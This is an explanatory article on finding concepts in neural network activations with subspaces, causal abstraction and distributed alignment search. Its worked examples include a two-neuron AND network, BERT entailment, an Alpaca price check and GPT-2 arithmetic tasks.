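# Finding concepts in neural networks with subspaces and causal abstraction, without a feature dictionary

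## Subspaces, activation swaps and what it means to implement an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Anyone who has a network's weights can write out every arithmetic step it performs, but those steps involve thousands of unnamed numbers and explain little to a human reader. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description of which intermediate quantities the network computes, where it represents them, and how they lead to the output.

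One large research programme tries to list every feature that a layer of a network represents. In the methods described here, a researcher instead picks one concept, or writes down one small algorithm that the network might be running, and looks for the part of the layer that would carry it. To test this guess, the researcher copies that part from the run on one input into the run on another. If the output changes in the way the algorithm requires, the result supports the guess. Judging how strongly it does so takes some linear algebra and a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

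### Activations, bases and subspaces

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each position in the input text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 entries, so we can picture it as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Each entry is the value of one neuron, so the neurons supply a basis, a set of directions that serve as coordinates.

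Any other 768 independent directions could replace that basis and would locate the same point with different numbers. A single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, reject individual neurons as sufficient units of analysis. A concept may instead lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of neurons, or spread over several such directions. One or more of these directions span a subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin of activation space.

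The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts in subspaces, which can have more than one dimension. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of the days of the week and the months, which some networks arrange in a circle. Computing with them requires the whole plane of the circle, not just one direction in it.

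### Feature dictionaries and whether they are unique

A feature dictionary is a single list of directions meant to describe all of a layer's activations at once. The usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries of the dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a longer list of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up dictionary directions in those proportions:

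$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,f(h) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one entry, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the coefficients sparse and non-negative. Training minimises the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, usually with a penalty for using many entries at once. If the learned entries were the true ones, a researcher could read off everything the layer represents.

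In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say a "true" set of units would have to be canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They test completeness with SAE stitching, which inserts entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same layer and measures the change in reconstruction error. They apply it to eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and to two on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

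Some inserted entries lowered the error, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, one entry in the 1,536-entry dictionary responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest entries in the 768-entry dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs that activate the entry. Other insertions raised the error because the smaller dictionary already held the same information in another form.

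Training ever larger dictionaries does not solve the problem, because the sparsity penalty rewards merged entries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six entries can describe this with two active at a time, but nine merged entries ("blue square", "red circle") need only one active at a time, so the penalty favours them. To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, with about four active per direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance in those directions. It split an "Einstein" entry into pieces for science, fame, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original entry out of five 73% of the time. Some entries may not decompose so neatly, since 45% of the variance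 is unexplained, and the study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

The dictionary an SAE learns is not unique either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired up the entries of two runs to maximise average similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their entries. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,768 entries, they shared 42%. Even across nine runs, about 35% of a run's entries had no partner in any of the others. Many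 of these unmatched entries had clear and accurate descriptions, so a readable entry may still disappear on retraining.

But the differences between runs follow a pattern. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of entries came back in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none, and the stable entries accounted for most of the performance on reconstruction and next-word prediction. The unstable entries from different runs spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspace.

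A synthetic test shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the entries for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. A plane has no preferred axes, so different runs represented it with different directions. The researchers do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way. Where it does, the subspace is the better unit of study because retraining preserves it but not its individual entries.

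### Causal models and interchange interventions

A researcher needs a hypothesis about the network's computation to say what a subspace does. The theory of causal abstraction expresses this hypothesis as a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, meaning a function that sets its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model with neurons as variables, and a small algorithm with named variables is one too. The algorithm is called the high-level causal model.

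For example, an algorithm can compute the logical AND of inputs $P$ and $Q$ using a variable $V_1$ that copies $P$ and a variable $V_2$ that copies $Q$. It outputs true (T) if both variables are true and false (F) otherwise. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value. On the inputs (F, T), the algorithm outputs F, but it outputs T if an intervention holds $V_1$ at T.

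An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes the held value from a second run. One runs the model $M$ on a source input $s$, records the value of a variable $X$, and then runs $M$ on a base input $b$ with $X$ held at the recorded value:

$$\mathrm{II}(M, s, X)(b) = M_{X \leftarrow X(M(s))}(b)$$

Here $X(M(s))$ is the value that $X$ takes when $M$ processes $s$. The operation is defined for both the algorithm and the network, so we can use it to compare them.

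The comparison also requires a decision about which part of the network goes with which variable, and a function $\tau$ that translates network values into the algorithm's values. For outputs, $\tau$ might turn any positive score into T. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, then define causal abstraction as follows. A high-level model $H$ abstracts a network $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets aligned parts $I$ to values $i$,

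$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. This is a much stronger requirement than correct answers, which cover only the case with no intervention.

Nobody knows $\tau$ for the intermediate variables beforehand. Geiger and colleagues (2025) construct it from ordinary runs. If an input sets the aligned part of the network to $z$ and the high-level variable to $v$, then $\tau$ maps $z$ to $v$. If two inputs produce the same $z$ but different values of $v$, no such map exists and the abstraction fails.

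Perfect abstraction is rare in networks trained on hard tasks, so researchers report a graded score, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a high-level variable $X$ and the aligned part $Y$ of the network, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\tau\big(\mathrm{II}(L, s, Y)(b)\big) = \mathrm{II}(H, \tau(s), X)\big(\tau(b)\big)\Big\}$$

The sum runs over $N$ pairs of base and source inputs, and the translation $\tau$ applies here to inputs and outputs. The term in braces is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The score therefore depends on the input pairs, and the 2025 version of the definition explicitly includes their distribution.

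### A two-neuron network that computes AND

The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates these definitions with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for T and 0 for F. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs T if the score is above zero.

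| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | F |
| F, T | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | F |
| T, F | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | F |
| T, T | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | T |

The network's answers are all correct, but this doesn't establish that it implements the algorithm with $V_1$ and $V_2$. The obvious alignment to test is $V_1$ with the first neuron and $V_2$ with the second. Suppose the base is (F, T) and the source is (T, T). In the algorithm, $V_1$ takes the value T from the source and $V_2$ is already T, so the output is T. In the network, the first neuron takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second stays at 0.94. The score is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is F. One such mismatch is enough to refute the abstraction under this alignment.

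The algorithm is fine, but each neuron mixes the two inputs, so copying the first neuron also brings over some of the source's second input. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees undoes the mixing and gives the coordinates $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. Copying $y_1$ from the source, keeping $y_2$ from the base and rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28. The score is then 0.08 and the output is T, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap also works under this alignment.

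Written generally, with $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activations, the patched activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_1}(R\,h_s)\big)$$

where $R$ is the alignment map (here the rotation), $Y_1$ is the set of coordinates assigned to the variable and $Y_0$ is everything else. In a real network nobody knows $R$ in advance, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed.

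The toy network also shows that a wrong alignment can still get a high IIA. There are sixteen ways to choose a base and a source. When $V_1$ is wrongly assigned to the first neuron, fifteen of the sixteen swaps still agree with the algorithm, so IIA is about 94%. The correct output is F in twelve of the sixteen cases, so a network that always output F would reach 75%.

### What depends on the choice of coordinates

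A subspace stays the same whichever basis describes it, and some of that independence carries over to patching. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span a subspace $U$. The matrix $P = VV^\top$ then sends every activation to the nearest point of $U$. Any other such basis has the form $VQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, and

$$(VQ)(VQ)^\top = V\,QQ^\top V^\top = VV^\top$$

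The basis inside $U$ thus drops out. The subspace patch that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe uses this projector. It replaces the base's component in $U$ with the source's and leaves the perpendicular component alone:

$$h' = h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b)$$

In a swap, the part left alone matters as much as the part copied. A complement of $U$ is a subspace that meets $U$ only at the origin and together with $U$ spans the whole space. If $U$ is a plane in ordinary space, any line through the origin that lies outside the plane is a complement, and each line gives a different way of splitting a point into a part in the plane and a remainder. Each complement therefore has its own projector onto $U$. *NObSP* (2026), a paper on decomposing networks with such projections, defines the oblique projector as one that moves every vector parallel to the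 complement until it reaches $U$. This sends every vector in the complement to zero, including those that a perpendicular projection would not.

The AND network illustrates this difference. Let $U$ be the line that carries the first input, and take (F, T) as the base and (T, F) as the source. With the perpendicular line as complement, the patch moves the activation one unit forward along $U$. The score is 0.08 and the output is T, which is correct. With the axis of the first neuron as complement, the position along $U$ depends only on the second neuron, which both inputs affect. The patch then moves the activation about 1.75 units backward along the same line, the score drops to −3.44, and the output is F.

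When $U$ is a single direction $u$, every projector has the form $P = u\,w^\top$ with $w^\top u = 1$. For an activation $x$, $w^\top x$ is the amount of the concept it contains, and the patch writes the new amount along $u$. The complement consists of all activations with $w^\top x = 0$. Yao and colleagues stress that the two vectors transform differently when an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates, with $u$ becoming $Au$ and $w$ becoming $A^{-\top}w$. A perpendicular patch along a unit vector sets $w = u$, but this equality can fail after a change of coordinates.

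Orthogonality therefore depends on the choice of inner product, as do all angles and lengths. Invertible linear maps preserve subspaces, their dimensions and how they intersect, but they can change angles. For example, doubling the first hidden neuron of the AND network and halving its weight in the output leaves the function unchanged. But the lines that carry the two inputs, which were perpendicular, now cross at about 64 degrees, so no rotation can place them on separate axes.

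Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have the same freedom inside their attention heads, which compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and compensating in the key weights leaves the output unchanged, and Yao and colleagues prove that no inner product stays the same under all such changes. This change does not affect the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, so it gives no reason to reject claims about angles there.

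A similar freedom exists at the output end. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an invertible change to the vectors for contexts, with a compensating change to the vectors for words, leaves every output probability unchanged. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this freedom to choose the "causal inner product", which corrects for correlations in the representation space so that concepts that can vary independently are roughly perpendicular. This is a sensible convention, but the model's outputs do not determine it. Dictionaries also depend on the choice of geometry, because the SAE's training loss measures the squared length of the error. A linear change of coordinates preserves that loss for every possible error only if it preserves lengths.

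### Working without a dictionary still takes assumptions

Concept-first methods don't need a feature dictionary, but they still rely on many assumptions. DAS requires the researcher to supply a high-level causal model with named variables, a layer and position to search, the number of dimensions for each variable, and base and source inputs for which the algorithm determines the right answers. The standard version also restricts the alignment map to rotations, which builds in both linearity and the inner product of the neuron basis.

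*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly as a methodological assumption to justify linear tools such as probes and SAEs. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues prefer to treat each proposed decomposition as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. Their definitions allow any invertible alignment map, linear or not.

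These methods do avoid having to account for the whole layer in one list. A rotation also loses no information, so if the source is the same as the base, the swap returns the original activation exactly. An SAE in practice always leaves some reconstruction error, so Geiger and colleagues class it as an approximate translation of the network. However, the narrower methods cover less of the layer because they search only for variables that someone thought to name.

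## Learning where a variable is stored: an equality task, sentence entailment and a price check

We could undo the rotation in the AND network because we knew its weights and they were simple. In a larger network we have to search, and there are usually too many sets of neurons to test one by one. A layer of 32 neurons, for example, has about 600 million possible sets of 16. In the 2023 paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds because it gradually adjusts one rotation instead of testing each set.

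### How the search works

The researcher freezes the trained network, then picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, $k$, for each variable of the algorithm. The original method doesn't learn any of these settings, so people repeat the search with several choices.

Each training example has a base input, a source input, the variable to swap, and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing $P = X + Y$ and then $P + Z$. With (4, 2, 8) as the base and (3, 6, 1) as the source, $P$ is 6 in the base and 9 in the source. Replacing the base's $P$ with the source's gives the counterfactual answer 9 + 8 = 17, which differs from both the base's answer (14) and the source's (10). The algorithm can generate as many of these answers as the researcher wants. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that three later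 variants of DAS also take their training target from an executable high-level model.

The network then performs the matching swap, taking the first $k$ coordinates after the rotation $R_\theta$ from the source. At first $R_\theta$ is arbitrary and the output is often wrong. Training lowers the loss

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathrm{DII}(L, R_\theta, s, Y_1)(b),\ \mathrm{II}(H, \tau(s), X)(\tau(b))\Big)$$

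Here $\mathrm{DII}$ (distributed interchange intervention) is the network's output distribution after the swap in the rotated coordinates $Y_1$, and the second term is the algorithm's counterfactual answer. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single right answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives it. IIA would be a poor training target because it only counts matching answers, and a tiny change in the rotation usually changes none of them. The cross-entropy changes smoothly, so its gradient, passed back through the frozen upper layers, gives the direction in which to turn $R_\theta$.

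The software keeps $R_\theta$ orthogonal during training. When an algorithm has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. The training examples include swaps of one variable and swaps of both at once, with each value taken from a different source.

Finally, the researcher measures IIA, preferably on pairs not used for fitting. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, used DAS to study how the language model Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. A single direction fitted on 16 examples reached an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but 0.688 on new ones, so they used 128 examples instead. With two-digit numbers, a second fit from a different starting point then found almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99), and both directions had an IIA of 0.94 on new examples. With three-digit numbers, the cosine similarity was 0.82.

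The loss measures only whether swapping the subspace produces the right answers, so the subspace need not resemble the concept it is named after.

### Equality between pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if

$$(w = x) = (y = z)$$

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer network with 16 or 32 neurons per layer. It answered perfectly, even for objects that had not appeared in training.

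The natural algorithm computes whether $w = x$ and whether $y = z$, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the left equality, and one that stores only the identity of $w$ and makes all the comparisons in the last step. All three always give the right answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

Swaps can distinguish a subspace that stores the left equality from one that stores the identity of $w$. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, C, D, E). The left pair matches in both, so swapping the left equality leaves the answer true. Swapping the identity of $w$ turns the base into (C, A, B, B), which makes the answer false, so no subspace can satisfy both predictions.

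| Variables in the algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over neurons, layer 1 | Nearest neuron-aligned match, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of $w$ | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm across the network and subspace sizes the researchers tried. Chance is about 0.50. In layer 1, DAS found a perfect match for the two equalities and almost none for the identity of $w$. The scores fall in later layers, presumably because the network has by then merged the two equalities into one answer.

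The last two columns show scores for neuron-based baselines. The "brute-force" search only tried blocks of adjacent neurons, because a full search was infeasible. The other baseline replaced the learned rotation with the closest reordering of the neurons. It reached 0.73, so the block search had missed better sets of neurons, but neither baseline came near 1.00.

Geiger and colleagues measured these results on the training pairs and reported the best of three runs. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the results, because the rotation matrix has at most 1,024 entries and the team generated 640,000 pairs to train it.

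A perfect swap of the left equality could still mean either that the subspace stores whether $w$ and $x$ match, or that it stores both objects and later layers compare them. To find out, Geiger and colleagues fixed the first rotation and trained a second one inside the equality subspace, looking for a subspace half the size that carried the identity of $w$. The best IIA was 0.51, which is chance. They concluded that the network encodes an abstract relation, separate from the objects it relates.

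### Entailment between words in BERT

The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, which the researchers fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in a single word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "a man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction. People who are not playing instruments are not playing sitars, but people who are not playing sitars may be playing another instrument.

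A short algorithm solves the task with two true-or-false variables. One records whether the sentences contain a negation, and the other whether the word in the first sentence entails the word in the second. If there is a negation, the algorithm reverses the word relation.

Geiger and colleagues searched only the activation at a marker token, because BERT's classifier takes its input from that position. At layer 9, they used DAS to find 256 dimensions for negation and another 256 for word entailment, with an IIA of 1.00. The best neuron-aligned match reached 0.51. For an algorithm with word entailment as its only variable, 64 dimensions were enough for an IIA of 1.00.

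The entailment result resembled the equality result until the researchers trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace. There they found a smaller subspace that behaved like the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the entailment subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words, and that it did not store the entailment relation itself.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The full rotation matrix has about 590,000 entries, while the training sets had 10,000 to 24,000 examples, and the reported scores again come from the training data. The way the researchers built the word swaps may also introduce a confound. To keep every comparison meaningful, they chose a new word related to the one in the base's first sentence and then wrote source sentences containing the new pair. If the source repeats the base's first word, as the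 description suggests, its entailment relation is always the one the word swap should produce. A subspace containing only the relation would then pass the test too.

### Why a perfect score can carry the wrong label

The general problem doesn't depend on how the BERT case turns out. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two words and let $E = g(p, q)$ be the relation between them. Suppose the final answer depends on the words only through $E$. If a subspace holds $p$ and $q$, a swap brings over both words from the source, and the later layers compute

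$$g(p_s, q_s) = E_s$$

Swapping $E$ would have put that same value there. The output is the same in every case, so IIA is 100% whether the subspace holds the relation or only the information needed to compute it.

A perfect score for $E$ therefore means that the subspace contains enough information to determine $E$, and that the rest of the base's activation doesn't interfere. The network may not have computed $E$ yet. If the subspace stores the pair of words rather than $E$, a researcher may not be able to read "entails" or "doesn't entail" off it with a simple threshold.

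The second rotation is a good remedy, but it only detects the alternatives that someone thinks to test. Even the equality result leaves some doubt. The network's first layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero, so it could easily compute differences between the features of $w$ and $x$, which are all zero when the objects match. A subspace of differences could therefore pass the equality test, and it would fail the identity test because a difference doesn't reveal which objects produced it. This code would be more abstract than a list of objects, but it wouldn't be a plain true-or-false value.

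Hindupur and colleagues ran into a related problem in Qwen. They fitted a direction at the position of the second number to encode that number, but it partly encoded which of the two numbers was larger. This can easily happen because the training pairs rewarded a change in which number was larger, and a direction that encodes this comparison can cause that change directly. They noticed the problem when they plotted the activations against the second number, and they used the direction of greatest variance at that site instead.

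They also looked for evidence beyond the fitted directions. A fitted subspace is more convincing when specific parts of the network write to it and read from it. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two numbers lie along nearly perpendicular directions in a plane. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 then do much of the comparison. When the researchers swapped in the plane's values from another run but froze those neurons, the swap lost much of its effect.

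### Letting the search choose the size of the subspace

Plain DAS is hard to use in large models because the researcher has to guess $k$. For an activation with 1,024 entries, trying every $k$ would take 1,024 runs at every layer and position. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which removes the guesswork by learning $k$ along with the rotation.

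The idea is to make the edge of the subspace movable. After the rotation, the coordinates have an order from 1 to $d$, and variable $j$ gets those between two boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. A hard boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so Wu and colleagues blur it. Coordinate $i$ gets the weight

$$(M_j)_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

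where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls the amount of blur. For one variable with mask $M$, the patched activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1 - M)\circ R\,h_b + M \circ R\,h_s\big)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so each coordinate is a mixture of base and source.

Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 300. With $\beta = 50$, coordinate 250 takes about 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 350 takes about 27%. Training can move the boundary because a small shift changes these proportions. The researchers lower $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1 during training. By the end, coordinate 250 comes entirely from the source and coordinate 350 entirely from the base. For the final evaluation they round every weight to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary subspace swap.

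The published loss is the same cross-entropy as before, with no term that rewards a smaller subspace, so a subspace smaller than the learned one might also work. In Wu and colleagues' successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger subspace for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. In both versions of the model studied, it filled about half of the 4,096 dimensions, which does much less to locate the variable.

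### A price check in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that a Stanford group made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and tells the model to say yes only if the amount is within the range. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly without further training. The task is easy, but the researchers had trouble finding any problem with intermediate steps that the open models of 2023 could solve reliably.

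They wrote four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. One has a single variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound. Another adds a variable for whether it is below the upper bound and answers yes if both are true. A third computes the midpoint of the range and checks whether the amount is close enough to it. The last treats the whole range as one variable and compares the amount with it at the end.

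In one of the paper's examples, the base has the range 2.50–7.50 and the amount 1.50, which is too low. The source has the range 3.50–8.50 and the amount 9.50, which is too high. The right answer to both is no. Copying "above the lower bound" from the source into the base should change the answer to yes, because the base's amount is already below its upper bound. A subspace that carried the amount itself would fail this test, because 9.50 is also above the base's range and the answer would stay no.

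The team searched seven layers and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table shows the best score for any layer and token, and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Above the lower bound, below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
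| The whole range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The random baselines are higher for the midpoint and the range because those swaps change the correct answer less often. Picking the best cell in a grid inflates all the scores a little, but with 1,000 test examples that can't explain a gap of 36 to 40 points. The two algorithms with boundary checks scored slightly above Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reaches on its own.

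The high scores appear around layer 10, shortly after the amount, then drop for several tokens and return at the last token before the answer. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca checks the boundaries early and later copies the results to the position where it uses them.

The evidence that Alpaca doesn't use the midpoint or the whole range is weaker than the evidence that it uses the boundary checks. The midpoint and the range depend only on the instruction, which comes before the amount in the prompt. Alpaca could store them at those earlier tokens, which the search didn't cover, and read them later through attention. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove the structure is missing, since the variable might also be encoded nonlinearly.

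A subspace fitted to one kind of prompt could depend on an accidental feature of that kind of prompt. To check for this, the researchers kept the learned alignment fixed and changed the task.

- They fitted the lower-bound variable using only the range 5.49–8.49 and tested it on 2.51–5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the original range and 0.95 on the new one, so the subspace doesn't depend on one particular price.
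- They put irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, such as "Fireflies choreograph nightly light shows." With twenty of these, IIA for the two boundary checks was 0.83, compared with 0.86 before. The extra words also move everything else to a new position in the prompt.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", and IIA was again 0.83. The alignment carried over poorly only in the top three layers at the last token, where the model is presumably already preparing the specific word it will print.

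On a set of inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism runs in these cases but narrowly misses the right output.

The tests on new prompts are the strongest part of the study, especially because alignments that the same search fitted to an untrained LLaMA failed all of them. However, the paper reports no second rotation like the one in the BERT experiment. The "above the lower bound" subspace might hold both the amount and the lower bound for later layers to compare. Such a subspace would also pass the swap in the example and carry over to new ranges. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Alpaca handles the two boundaries separately, but it does not show whether the subspace contains the results of the checks or the numbers being compared.

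### When the score falls short of 100%

Most searches end with an intermediate IIA. Geiger and colleagues recommend comparing the scores of candidate algorithms, since the one with the higher IIA is the better approximation. The comparison doesn't explain what an IIA of 70% means, though. The algorithm might be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it might be a misleading description of how the network handles all of them.

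Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. They ran DAS at every layer for each quantity the network might hold: the three numbers, the three pairwise sums and the total. Up to layer 4, each number had its own subspace with high IIA, so the network had not yet added any of them. By layer 11, only the total had such a subspace. Between those layers, none of the pairwise sums fitted perfectly. $X + Y$ fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't see $Z$ while it processes $Y$.

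The total had a perfect score at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added any numbers. This is a clear case of the labelling problem, because a subspace that holds all three numbers also determines their sum. Pîslar and colleagues call the algorithm with only the total the "trivial model". It is always accurate but doesn't explain how the network gets its answer.

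The messy middle layers suggested to them that the network is at different stages of the computation for different inputs. They therefore divide the inputs into groups and assign each group its own algorithm. At a given layer, for example, the network may already have computed $X + Y$ for some inputs while still holding $Z$ separately for others. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to the trivial model. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that don't end up there:

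$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

IIA and strength trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a perfect IIA but a strength of zero, while assigning them all to one detailed algorithm gives a strength of 1 but usually a lower IIA.

To find the groups, the researchers test swaps between every pair of inputs in both directions under each algorithm. They record the results in a graph where two inputs have a full link if both swaps succeed, half a link if only one does and no link if neither does. For a chosen minimum IIA, a greedy procedure collects the largest well-connected group it can find for any algorithm, removes those inputs and repeats.

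The gains from combining algorithms were clearest in a second task, where GPT-2 evaluates short logical expressions with two truth values and several possible negations. When the required IIA was 100%, some single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination of two covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although each of its algorithms covered less than half alone. When the researchers lowered the requirement to 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs, so combining them brought no benefit and the test could not distinguish between these hypotheses.

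Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because the procedure starts with one algorithm's best group and then adds inputs from another. The logic task also has only 64 possible inputs, and the procedure chooses the groups after seeing which swaps succeed. Such a combined model is more informative if there is a recognisable reason why each input belongs to its group.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such reasons. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute

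$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

where each $o$ is true or false, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". They began with an algorithm that contained only the final answer, $o_5$. At one position in layer 7, DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, one group consisted of inputs where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false. For those inputs the answer is simply $o_3$. The subspace had been carrying $o_3$, and the algorithm lacked a variable for $o_1 \wedge o_2$.

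A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the subspace holds only $o_3$, and each of the three values is true half the time. The swap can give the wrong answer only if the source's $o_3$ is false (probability 1/2) and the base and source differ in $o_1 \wedge o_2$ (probability 3/8). The expected IIA is then 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, close to the score they found. Li and colleagues added the missing variable, repeated the procedure and recovered the full structure of the formula.

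The same approach works on a pretrained model, though less completely. Li and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B ten statements about who filled what with which drink, then asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swaps in both directions. The successes came mostly from questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the failures from the middle of the list. A classifier using only the position picked out new inputs on which IIA was 90%.

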